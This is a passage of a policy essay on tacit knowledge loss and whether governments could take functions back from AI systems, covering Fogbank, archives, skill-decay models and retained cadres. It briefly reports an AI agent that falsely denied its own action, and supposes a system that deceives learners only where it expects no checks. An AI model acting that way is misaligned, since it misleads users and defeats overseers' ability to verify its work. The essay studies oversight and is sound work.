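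According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, almost all the staff who knew how to make it had by then retired or left, and the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had kept few records of the process in the 1980s. The NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile it would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material.

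NNSA did not follow this plan. It moved money from the pilot plant to other warheads, and dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned against this kind of confidence. The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready in September 2008.

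GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. The agency spent $22 million of that on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills. In 2009 the agency expected the whole refurbishment to cost about $3.1 billion, so the $22 million was less than 1 per cent of the total.

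In a 2009 article, which TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes and summarises, Los Alamos explained what had gone wrong. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new Fogbank was purer than the old, and the warhead needed the impure version. The original purification method had left an impurity behind, and a later stage of production depended on its effects. Nobody had known this, so nobody had measured or controlled the impurity. Once investigators had found the cause, staff deliberately added the right amount of the impurity.

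No document contained this fact, and no veteran could have supplied it in an interview. Similarly, builders of early TEA lasers got the length of the electrical lead right by copying a working machine, without knowing that the length mattered. Veterans who kept running the old plant in the old way would probably have continued to produce the impurity by accident. But an institution that replaces its equipment and methods can lose this protection, however many experts it has kept.

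NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In its *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2009), it said it had needed to rebuild production from scratch, and that anyone starting to make a complicated material should expect such difficulties. It conceded that retirements had made the task harder.

The agency had an obvious reason to play down the problem, but it was partly right, because staff couldn't have forgotten something nobody had ever known. GAO also gives the agency's account some support. The delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matched the programme's delay, and GAO blames the late opening on an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. With another year to experiment, staff might have found the impurity in time. The case shows that records can leave out something essential, but it doesn't show how much of the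 delay was due to lost know-how.

Supporters of new warhead designs had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to stop refurbishing old warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, replied in *Curating the Stockpile* that restoring production had needed only "some emphasis". That seems to understate the difficulty, since the emergency effort of 2007 missed its deadline, but production did resume without most of the people who had first made the material.

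### The boxes from Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in American nuclear weapons. Unlike the makers of Fogbank, its staff wrote nearly everything down. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures, technical drawings and reports, covering 1952 to 1989. When the plant shut down after federal investigators raided it, somebody sent the boxes to a vault in Denver, where they were nearly forgotten.

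Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says in a magazine issue about preserving knowledge that these records still help its staff make better-informed decisions. The laboratory has an interest in praising its own archive and doesn't measure how much time or money the records have saved. The head of its data division also writes in the same issue that mentors have to pass on lessons that "can't be found in manuals or databases".

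The laboratory has millions of other documents, and its staff calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue them. It therefore built an AI tool called Terrier, which can search more than two million of them. Early on, the developers interviewed weapons experts to learn which concepts mattered and how they were connected. Language models now do much of the indexing, and experts can review the results. Terrier answers questions with relevant results from the documents instead of a general answer of its own, so users can read the originals.

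A tool like this makes explicit knowledge much easier to find. It could not have found the answer to the Fogbank problem, because no document identified the impurity. But Fogbank's original makers had noted failures similar to the later ones, and a good search might have brought those notes to someone's attention.

### Which kinds of tacit knowledge records can carry

Records are best at preserving relational knowledge that somebody has noticed and is willing to write down. They can also preserve unnoticed facts by accident. In the invented benefits office, no manual would mention that the post room puts the claimant's letter on top of the medical report. But if the archivist scanned complete files in their original order, a researcher could notice the pattern years later. An institution facing a hiatus should therefore keep some raw material, such as whole case files, daily logs and rejected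 work, as well as descriptions of its procedures.

Somatic, or bodily, skill cannot be stored in documents in the same way. A welding procedure can specify the metal and the temperature, but a new welder still has to practise. Records can improve that practice by providing realistic exercises and examples of good work, such as old medical files with the officials' notes.

An archive records collective knowledge only as it stood at one date. A careful reader might learn to imitate old decisions quite well, but could not tell how the same officials would have responded to a new treatment or a change in public opinion. The weapons designer who gave up on his textbook had met a similar problem in a technical field.

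### Why Collins thinks machines lack collective knowledge

Unlike an archive, an AI system can apply what it has absorbed to a new case. Still, Collins, who has written about artificial intelligence for decades, thinks that AI systems cannot yet store collective knowledge.

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) applies his account of collective knowledge to machines. Older AI programs followed rules people had written, so they went out of date as society changed. Neural networks can learn from whatever people are currently writing, which Collins accepts is much closer to how humans join a society. But a child first learns language and the difference between true and false in a small group of people who can be trusted, whereas a language model starts with the internet, where a crank's opinion looks much like anyone else's. Its developers then try to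 correct the result.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) apply this to science. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. The paper looked professional, but the physicists decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the argument reminded them of other attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small, closed groups. Language models have access to what physicists publish but not to those conversations.

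Collins and Thorne also deny that models' better answers come from better reasoning. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors, but about a year later language models were getting it right. They think this was because people had written about the altered puzzle by then, or because developers had corrected the models by hand. They also describe *overshadowing*, in which a model gives the standard answer to a familiar question even when a small change has made that answer absurd. A benefits system with this weakness might treat an unusual claim as the common kind it resembles.

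In *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026), Collins and three colleagues list 13 kinds of such failures and trace them mainly to where the models get their information.

### What current models can do

Collins and Thorne seem too pessimistic about language models' ability to reason. They wrote that the models had reached the level of a doctoral student in searching the literature but not in original thought. Yet in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have found the solutions in human writing, and their developers could not have programmed them in.

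AI success in mathematics is weaker evidence against Collins's view of collective knowledge, because the validity of a proof does not depend on what mathematicians currently think, whereas whether someone can cook "reliably" depends partly on what officials and judges now accept. Collins and Thorne themselves expect machines to do well in fields where everyone agrees on the methods and the remaining work is solving puzzles.

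Collins and Thorne also concede that their conclusion may not last. Models can now handle speech, so researchers could place one in a scientific community and let it learn from conversation, as Collins did. They think it would still lack the broad training that physicists receive before they specialise. This might be easier to arrange in an office than in a physics department. A system that had listened to every case discussion in the benefits office for ten years would have much of the exposure that Collins says models lack.

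The dispute is partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Davies's definition concerns the internal structure that causes and explains a speaker's performance and does not require belonging to a society, so Budding and Collins could both be right.

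An institution needs to know whether an AI system can do the work, whether it can teach people to do the work, and whether those people can check what it teaches. It can find this out without settling whether a machine can belong to society. A government that has already handed the work over presumably knows whether the system can do it, at least in ordinary cases, but a system that does a job well may still teach it badly.

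### Evidence that AI can pass on skilled practice

The best evidence on teaching comes from a company that sold business software. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 of its customer-support agents, who answered questions by text chat. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during these chats, which agents could use or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the most successful agents.

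With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 per cent, while the best agents became slightly faster but their work got slightly worse. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The novices' messages also became more like those of the skilled agents.

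The agents seem to have learned from using the assistant. When a technical fault stopped it from working, those who had been using it still did better than they had before they had it. This matters for an institution that wants its people to be able to work without the system.

The assistant found patterns in the best agents' conversations and passed them on to novices, so it spread knowledge that had been tacit. Nobody had to write down what the best agents did differently, and they might not have been able to explain it themselves. Most of this knowledge was probably relational, since it could in principle have gone into a manual. Some of it may have been collective, such as how to sound helpful to an annoyed customer, but the novices already knew a good deal about politeness from ordinary life.

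The conditions were unusually favourable, because the whole job took place in text and the assistant's training data contained almost everything a skilled agent did. A benefits interviewer's tone of voice, or a quiet word with a medical adviser, might leave no record. The company could also see which conversations had solved the customer's problem, so the assistant was learning from people known to be good at the job. Those people were still working and could supply new examples. After a long hiatus in human practice, the most recent examples would all be the AI system's own.

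### Learning the work from the system that took it over

Suppose an AI system has decided every disability claim for ten years and the government wants people to take over again. As a teacher, the system would have the great advantage of being the only one still doing the work. Retired officials would remember the standards of ten years ago, but the system would have dealt with every new treatment and court ruling since. Britain's submarine builders and the early laser builders likewise learned most from people who were still practising.

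The system would also be available to every recruit. It could set an exercise, comment on the recruit's decision and then change one detail to see whether the recruit noticed. Researchers could also test whether the order of documents affected the system's decisions by giving it the same claims with the claimant's letter sometimes first and sometimes last. This would not rule out an effect that occurs only in people, but they could test recruits in the same way.

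But the system might decide claims by a method that people cannot use. If it compared each claim with a million others in a few seconds, a recruit could not imitate it, just as a cyclist could not steer by calculating Polanyi's formula. Recruits could learn a simpler method from the system, but it would sometimes give different answers, and somebody would have to judge whether the differences were acceptable.

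The recruits would also learn the system's standard. After ten years, claimants' advisers and appeal judges might have adjusted to it as well, so its standard for "reliably" could have become the normal one. That would be convenient if the government only wanted people to take over the existing service, but a serious problem if it was taking the work back because it thought the system had been deciding claims badly. Collins warns in his 2024 paper that AI systems may end up socialising people to agree with them, when it should be the other way round.

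### Whether learners can check their teacher

A teacher who makes mistakes can still be useful if the learners can recognise the mistakes. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by two physicists of how convincing a misleading AI system could be. Colleagues set up two chatbots, one on gravitational waves and one on a physical constant, to treat a few fringe physics papers as authoritative. The physicists then put the same eleven questions to these chatbots and to ordinary ChatGPT and marked the answers out of ten.

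ChatGPT's answers scored between 6 and 10, while the fringe chatbots' answers almost all scored between 0 and 2. Both sets of answers were fluent and detailed, and the non-physicists on the team, including Collins, said they could not have told the difference without help.

The study suggests that a learner cannot judge an unfamiliar subject by how expert the teacher sounds. However, it was small, and the researchers did not test any members of the public. Nor is it evidence that ordinary systems teach nonsense, since ChatGPT did fairly well and the fringe chatbots were following their instructions. The researchers had told them not to cite sources, which removed the easiest way for a reader to become suspicious. A tool like Terrier, which leads its users back to the original documents, is safer in this respect.

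Checking what an AI system teaches matters most when people distrust it, and distrust may be why they are taking the work back. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had falsely denied something it had done, according to ABC News. An ordinary test may reveal a system's mistakes, but it could miss deception, because a system that misleads its learners might teach accurately wherever it predicts they will check.

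Even for honest mistakes, it matters a great deal how good the checkers are. Suppose that a share *p* of the system's lessons are wrong, and that a checker who looks at a wrong lesson recognises the error with probability *q*. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching at least one in *n* randomly chosen lessons is

1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of the lessons are wrong, an expert who recognises every error has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one error in a hundred lessons. A recruit who recognises a quarter of the errors has a 39 per cent chance. A recruit who finds no errors therefore has little evidence that the teacher is reliable.

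In some fields people can check the work without being able to do it. Some AI systems write mathematical proofs in a formal language called Lean, and a separate computer program can check the proofs, so mathematicians do not have to trust the system that wrote them. The first TEA lasers were nearly as easy to check. In a disability decision, an official can check the law and the arithmetic of the payment, but there is no such test for whether a claimant cooks "reliably", which is a matter of judgement. Other AI systems could offer second opinions, though they might share the first system's mistakes if their developers had used similar data.

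Officials who stop deciding claims may also lose the ability to check them, so it would be sensible to prepare some checks before the hiatus. Collins and his colleagues provide a good example. They asked several language models to write up an invented discovery involving a neutron star ten times as massive as the sun, although neutron stars cannot be much more than about 2.5 times as massive as the sun. Only one or two of the models flagged the impossible mass, and none pointed out that the detector could not have picked up the signal anyway. Newer models might do better, but people who knew the field were needed to design the test.

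The benefits office could have its experienced officials write a few hundred test claims before they left, each containing a mistake that a competent official should catch. It would need to store the claims and answers where the AI system could not read them. Years later, the office could use the claims to test the system and the recruits it had trained. Answers that depended on judgement would need revising by then, but a misread medical report or a wrongly added payment would still be a mistake.

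## Could a small cadre of officials take a function back from AI systems?

A government might want to take a function back because an AI system had begun to make bad decisions, or because ministers no longer trusted the system's supplier. Whether it could do so would depend partly on what its remaining officials had been doing in the meantime. So far governments have mostly lost experienced staff and given AI tools to the rest, which has made the problem more likely but has not yet created it.

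### How far governments have gone by late 2026

The United States has lost federal staff unusually fast. *‘Dumbsizing’* (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, 2026) puts the net loss between January 2025 and August 2026 at about 280,000 people, or 12.1 per cent. About one employee in six left in a single year. *The number of federal employees is down* (Kettl, 2026) reports that the number of staff in grades 9 to 15, where federal experts typically work, fell by 16 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the whole workforce. The most experienced left at the highest rate. The education, energy and transportation departments lost experts faster than the justice and commerce departments did.

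About 141,000 people left through a programme that paid them for several months if they agreed to resign. By June 2026 agencies had hired nearly 20,600 people into the same units and occupations, or about one for every seven who left, often at a more junior level, according to an analysis reported by Government Executive (2026). In consumer safety inspection, 155 people left and agencies hired 155, so a headcount would show no loss even if the new inspectors knew less than those they replaced.

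OPM, the government's personnel office, defends the programme in *Last year’s workforce reductions were real*, which points out that agencies chose which positions to cut. But the programme made no attempt to keep the better performers. OPM has lost staff too. GAO warns that the cuts at OPM may worsen existing skills gaps, and notes that the office has proposed using AI tools in offices with fewer people. Grade and length of service are only rough measures of know-how, and none of these figures shows how much of the departed staff's work went to AI.

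Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT security at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that staff cuts had left his department without the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let AI agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the department monitored its networks continuously. He was speaking about IT, not about decisions on farm payments or food safety, and an official from another agency at the same event wanted to keep people involved.

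In Britain, the Department for Business and Trade inherited the negotiators the government recruited after the vote to leave the EU. *DBT's plans for 1,500 job cuts and office closures dubbed 'irrational'* (Dunton, 2025) describes a plan to shrink the department from 8,000 staff to 6,500. The union Prospect (2025) said that the department's Business Group would lose 38 per cent of its staff by March 2026. *Technology cannot replace trust* (Civil Service World, 2026), an opinion piece from another union, criticises the restructuring as "AI-enabled". In July 2026 the government also merged science and innovation work into the department, which will make it harder to isolate the effect of the cuts.

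The AI tool that the department has described in most detail is a modest one that answers staff questions using the department's intranet (Revell, 2026, *Introducing Ask DBT*). At the American drug regulator, the FDA, more than 70 per cent of staff had chosen to use an AI tool by late 2025, and the agency then introduced AI agents to help with reviews and inspections. A spokesperson quoted in Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews* said that the agents make no regulatory decisions and that staff check everything they produce.

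These are examples of assistance, because officials still decide. AI has taken over a function when it decides ordinary cases and officials no longer work them out for themselves. The boundary is least clear where a system drafts every decision and an official approves it. The official remains responsible in law but may have stopped practising how to decide cases. A government could check whether this has happened by recording how often officials reach their own decision before they see the system's.

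Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that organisations can cross this boundary without noticing, because a steady flow of plausible AI output makes human skill look unnecessary. Rohde offers no new data, but the Finnish accountants who lost their software had crossed the boundary in this way.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) explains how an organisation could lose its skill even if it foresaw the loss. In their model, staff look for errors using an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Human skill decays unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation weighs that cost against the harm from the errors it would otherwise miss.

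Three things help people to detect an error: what anyone could notice without special training (*B*), specialist skill (*K*) and the checker (*C*). If people wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound cases, the chance that they detect an error is

Φ(√(*B* + *K* + *C*) − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. When the checker fails completely, *C* falls to zero.

Gan and Gan set *B* at 0.25 and compare three organisations that differ only in their checkers. With the weakest checker, *C* is 2.25 and the organisation finds it worth keeping *K* at 5.12. *B*, *C* and *K* then add up to 7.62, and the organisation detects 86.8 per cent of errors. Without the checker, the total falls to 5.37, and people still detect 75 per cent of errors. With the best checker, *C* is 16 and the organisation lets *K* fall to 0.48.

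| Checker | Human skill kept (*K*) | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People without special training would detect about 13 per cent, so the organisation with the best checker has kept very little. It recovers because it starts rebuilding at once, but most of the damage comes in the first few periods.

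Skill falls because a good checker leaves few errors for skilled people to catch, so extra skill adds less while the checker works. Letting skill fall can be reasonable. The organisations in the illustration bear all the harm from missed errors, and over a long history the one with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15 per cent.

A benefits office has less reason to be careful, because claimants suffer most of the harm when it wrongly refuses them. In the model, if an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30 per cent of the harm, it keeps *K* at 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker fails, the organisation then detects 23 per cent of errors instead of 50 per cent.

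The length of interruptions matters as well as their frequency. Gan and Gan make both the middle checker's working spells and its interruptions longer, while still keeping it out of action for a fifth of the time. The benefit of a first unit of skill falls from 2.46 to 1.98 while the checker works, and rises to 4.38 once it has failed. An organisation that expects rare but long interruptions, of which taking a function back permanently would be the extreme case, therefore has less reason to prepare while everything is going well.

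Nor can an organisation rely on retraining people when the time comes. Suppose it needs 1 unit of skill and loses 10 per cent each period, and that new training first counts four periods after the checker fails. If it starts with exactly 1 unit, it has 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before help arrives. To have enough throughout, it must start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

A gap in practice raises the requirement. If each period were a year, and officials had already gone five years without practice when the checker failed, they would have needed to start with 1 / 0.9⁸, or about 2.32. The 10 per cent loss is only an example, and regular practice would reduce it, but a cadre that is barely adequate at the handover will not be adequate later.

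All these figures come from chosen assumptions. The nearest evidence from real work is a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Gan and Gan cite. Several medical centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of cases before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. If the doctors lost skill, they did so while still examining patients.

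But the study was observational. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or doctors may have tried less hard when the AI was switched off. It also doesn't show whether managers had cut back on training, the cause of the loss in the model. Gan and Gan suggest a better study, in which teams receive an AI tool in random order and researchers repeatedly test them without it.

Gan and Gan's model treats skill as a single stock, so it leaves out how different skills are distributed among a retained cadre. It also leaves out coordination, as they acknowledge. Ten officials from one team and ten who had never met could have the same *K*, although the experiments on transactive memory suggest that the first ten would work better together. Where a job needs several skills, Gan and Gan would measure each one separately, which deals with part of the distribution problem. Their example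 is a machine-learning conference that more than doubled its reviewers in a year but increased its senior reviewers, who settle disagreements, by only 32 per cent, so each senior reviewer had more papers to handle.

The model also depends on someone knowing what counts as an error. An official whose understanding of "reliably" is five years old may apply it precisely and still be wrong. The people in the model only have to find errors, but officials who took a function back would also have to make the decisions.

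### Scoring tacit knowledge one role at a time

Before handing work to AI, an organisation could try to identify the know-how it must keep. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol for this. All three work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, but the protocol is not the bank's official policy.

Under the protocol, a role must promise a net benefit of at least 15 per cent from automation and then score below 0.70 on each of four risks: lost tacit knowledge, lost resilience, future regulation and damage to public trust. Depending on the scores, the organisation automates the role, keeps it human, has AI assist a person who decides, or has AI do the work while a person supervises. The score for tacit knowledge is

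0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

where each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Codifiability means how fully someone could write the work down.

This is better than counting salaries saved, and it usefully comes before the decision to automate. But the threshold is surprisingly easy to pass. One of the researchers' examples, a senior role that needs a lot of expert judgement, passes with a score of about 0.56. They expect this kind of risk to rise by 0.03 a year as AI handles the routine cases, so the role would score about 0.71 after five years, when it would be too late to stop the handover.

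If managers believe a role is fully codifiable, its score cannot exceed 0.6, so it cannot fail this test. The benefits office's post room would pass easily because nobody knows that the order of the papers matters, so nobody would mark the work as hard to write down.

The larger problem is that the protocol scores one role at a time. Suppose the office's claims officials, medical advisers and appeals staff each score 0.5 on every risk. The office could automate all three roles, even though these groups together know how to settle a disputed claim and none of the scores measures that shared knowledge.

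Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recognise that safe decisions about single tasks can add up to an unsafe process. They therefore add a measure that they call *automation debt*:

automated minutes / total minutes

A warning follows if the automation debt, the share of work time that AI has replaced, reaches 0.80, unless regulations require a person at some step. Because this measures only time, it can miss a loss of teamwork. If a claim took 100 minutes of work and AI replaced only a five-minute call between the official and the medical adviser, the automation debt would be 0.05, even though that call might be where the two learned to work together.

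The exception for regulated steps creates another gap. In the researchers' example of a loan process, AI does the work at every step and a person supervises one step, as the rules require. That supervisor's presence is enough to cancel the warning. But in Gan and Gan's model, the organisation stops paying to maintain the skill of someone who relies on a good system in this way.

The weights and thresholds came from discussions within the laboratory, and the researchers tried the protocol on simplified roles, not on organisations that later automated them. An office using the protocol could also follow one difficult claim from application to appeal and ask who could still settle it, and who they would need to work with.

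### The benefits office after five years

Suppose the invented benefits office once had 200 staff who decided 100,000 claims a year, or 500 each. An AI system took over, and the office kept 20 officials. For five years they have answered policy questions and looked into complaints but decided no claims. Now the government wants people to decide claims again.

The 20 could start finding bad decisions immediately. They would notice a misread medical report or a refusal that ignored a serious illness, though they might miss a subtler error. They could compensate by questioning more decisions, but they would then review many sound ones unnecessarily. In Gan and Gan's model, when the checker fails at the organisation with the best checker, the detection rate is 21.5 per cent if the organisation flags 5 per cent of sound cases and 50.6 per cent if it flags 20 per cent.

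The officials could also set a provisional standard. New staff will need to be told what "reliably" means, and these officials know which distinctions are difficult. They should first decide the same 50 recent claims separately and compare the results, because after five years apart they may apply different standards. After some practice of their own, they could also teach recruits to question a distressed claimant or find the odd page in a medical file. The AI system could supply exercises if the government still trusted it enough.

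The officials could not handle the volume. Even if they had lost no speed and did nothing else, they would decide 10,000 claims a year, a tenth of the total. If they spent half their time teaching, they would decide 5,000.

Appeals would be another weakness. A contested claim needs an official to explain the decision, a medical adviser to comment on new evidence, and a lawyer to say whether the case is worth defending. Retained officials may remember how this worked, but the people they worked with would be gone. They would also have missed five years of court rulings, and their contacts at clinics and advice charities would have moved on. The software might not even have a screen for entering a decision by hand.

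The order of rebuilding matters because the 20 have little time to spare. The office should first make sure claimants continue to be paid. If the AI system is merely disappointing, it can keep deciding claims while staff learn. If nobody trusts it, the office could extend existing awards and delay refusals until an official has checked them. This would cost money, but wrongly paying someone for six months is usually easier to put right than wrongly leaving them with nothing.

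The officials should then bring themselves up to date by reading the rulings they have missed and talking to the judges and advisers who deal with claims now. It would make sense only then to form a team with a medical adviser, a lawyer and a clerk, and to give it all the claims from one district, from application to appeal.

The office would do better to take back whole districts than one stage of every claim. If people did the interviews and the AI system did everything else, nobody would practise passing a case from one specialist to another. The first district would also produce appeals, which are the best available check on whether the new standard is acceptable. The office should therefore open that district before hiring many recruits, even though the staff shortage would make it tempting to wait.

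Teaching capacity then limits recruitment. If each of the 20 veterans can train two people a year, and only veterans teach, training 180 recruits will take four and a half years. If recruits can teach after their first year, the office will have 60 trained people after one year, 180 after two, and its full 200 early in the third. But teachers with one year's experience will pass on more mistakes, so the office might let them teach ordinary claims and have veterans teach the difficult ones. Both estimates assume that nobody leaves.

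So 20 officials could restart the office, much as Britain's Los Alamos veterans could help to found a weapons programme, but they could not run it. The government would need several years to take the function back, and something would have to decide the remaining claims in the meantime. If the government had to rely on the AI system it wanted to replace, it could not take the function back quickly.

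### Three ways to employ 20 people

The five years would have gone differently if the office had spread its 20 officials out as advisers, assigned them to review the AI system's decisions, or kept them together as a small, complete unit that decided a share of real claims.

| | Scattered advisers | Reviewers of AI decisions | Small complete unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Good: up to 20 specialities, until people leave | Moderate: covers whatever cases they see | Moderate: too few people for every speciality |
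| Coordination | Poor: they rarely work together | Poor, unless they review cases jointly | Good: they settle whole cases together |
| Currency | Poor: they decide no claims | Mixed: they see new cases but may adopt the system's standard | Good, if the claims are varied and they handle the appeals |
| Main use today | Other work around the government | Finding the system's mistakes | A human standard to compare with the system's |

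Scattered advisers are the cheapest option because each can do another useful job. The office could choose them to cover its rarest specialities, but it would discover which skills it had lost only when it needed them.

Reviewers are useful now because they catch errors, but the number of decisions makes this difficult. If 20 reviewers had to check all 100,000 claims, each would have 5,000 a year, or about 23 every working day. They would have roughly 20 minutes for a case that once took a member of staff more than three hours. With so little time, most people would just check whether the system's answer seemed reasonable. If human review means checking every claim, Rojas's complaint about resources makes sense.

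A review that preserved skill would have to be slower. Reviewers could record their own decisions on a random tenth of the claims before seeing the system's. The office could also plant known mistakes among the cases, as Gan and Gan recommend, to check whether reviewers were still reading carefully. The reviewers would still not interview claimants or defend decisions at appeal.

The complete unit might have a dozen claims officials, with medical advisers, lawyers, appeals staff and a clerk. It would decide 10,000 claims a year from beginning to end, giving each person as much practice as the old office did. If those claims were selected at random, the government could compare the unit's decisions with the AI system's on similar claims. The office should also send the unit extra claims involving rare conditions, and leave them out of the comparison, because a condition that appears in one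 claim in 2,000 would otherwise come up only about five times a year.

Some regulators already require a minimum amount of real practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rule that a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Anyone who falls short needs 40 hours of supervised work before returning, and everyone takes an annual test. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A minimum is useful only if someone records the practice, and in 2016 government auditors found that the American aviation regulator could not determine how often pilots flew by hand.

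A test can supplement these records, but one small test will detect only large changes. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones could distinguish people who catch half the errors from people who catch 90 per cent. A test of that size could not reliably detect a decline over a single period. The benefits office would have to repeat the test over several years or combine the scores of many officials.

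The complete unit seems clearly the best of the three options for a government that seriously wants to be able to take the work back. It is the only one that keeps people practising the connections between jobs, which the surviving designers and engineers at Los Alamos had partly lost. The office could also keep a list of former specialists willing to help with what its 20 people cannot know. But this ranking is a judgement drawn from other kinds of work, and someone who cared mainly about the system's present mistakes could reasonably prefer the reviewers.

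### The case against paying for any of them

The drawback of the complete unit is that its officials may make more mistakes than the AI system. If the system gets 2 per cent of claims wrong and the officials get 6 per cent wrong, having the officials decide 10,000 claims a year produces 400 additional wrong decisions. These would affect disabled claimants chosen at random, for the sake of a capability the government might never use. The office could have the AI system check each decision after the officials record it, and have a person reconsider any disagreement. That would prevent many of the errors and teach the officials something. But if people nearly always deferred to the system, it would be hard to say that they still decided claims.

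The 20 officials would also cost £1.2 million a year at salaries of £60,000 each. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year of taking the work back, the cadre would break even only if it saved about £60 million when that happened. A cadre for a large benefits system might easily save that much by reducing delays and wrong payments. Cadres for most small functions would not, and a government with hundreds of automated functions could not afford a complete unit for each.

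Other safeguards may work better than a retained cadre. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second way to check the work, can safely postpone decisions, or can get independent experts in time. The benefits office could extend awards for months, but air traffic control cannot pause while recruits train. Britain rebuilt its ability to negotiate trade deals after keeping almost no negotiators, although it could learn from countries that had never stopped negotiating.

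Perhaps the most practical objection is that a government unhappy with one AI system would probably buy another rather than give the work back to officials. Few people now want to replace computers with clerks who do sums by hand, and in ten years the idea of 200 officials deciding claims may seem just as odd. The government would still need people who could tell whether the new system was better than the old one, but careful reviewers might be able to do that without the government having to maintain the ability to run the whole office.

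A cadre can make a risky handover look safe. Ministers may give up more control if they believe that experts could take the function back, and the cadre's members have an interest in encouraging that belief. The government would be better off knowing that it had no fallback than relying on one that had stopped working years ago. If it is unwilling to give a cadre real cases and publish the cadre's test results, it probably shouldn't fund one.

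These objections are persuasive for functions that can wait or that other institutions still carry out with people. They are much weaker where a pause would do serious harm and every comparable institution has handed the work to similar AI systems. A second system might then share the first one's faults, other governments would want the same few experts at the same time, and nobody elsewhere would still be practising. Keeping a small complete unit would be expensive, but the government could not buy a substitute once the AI system had failed.
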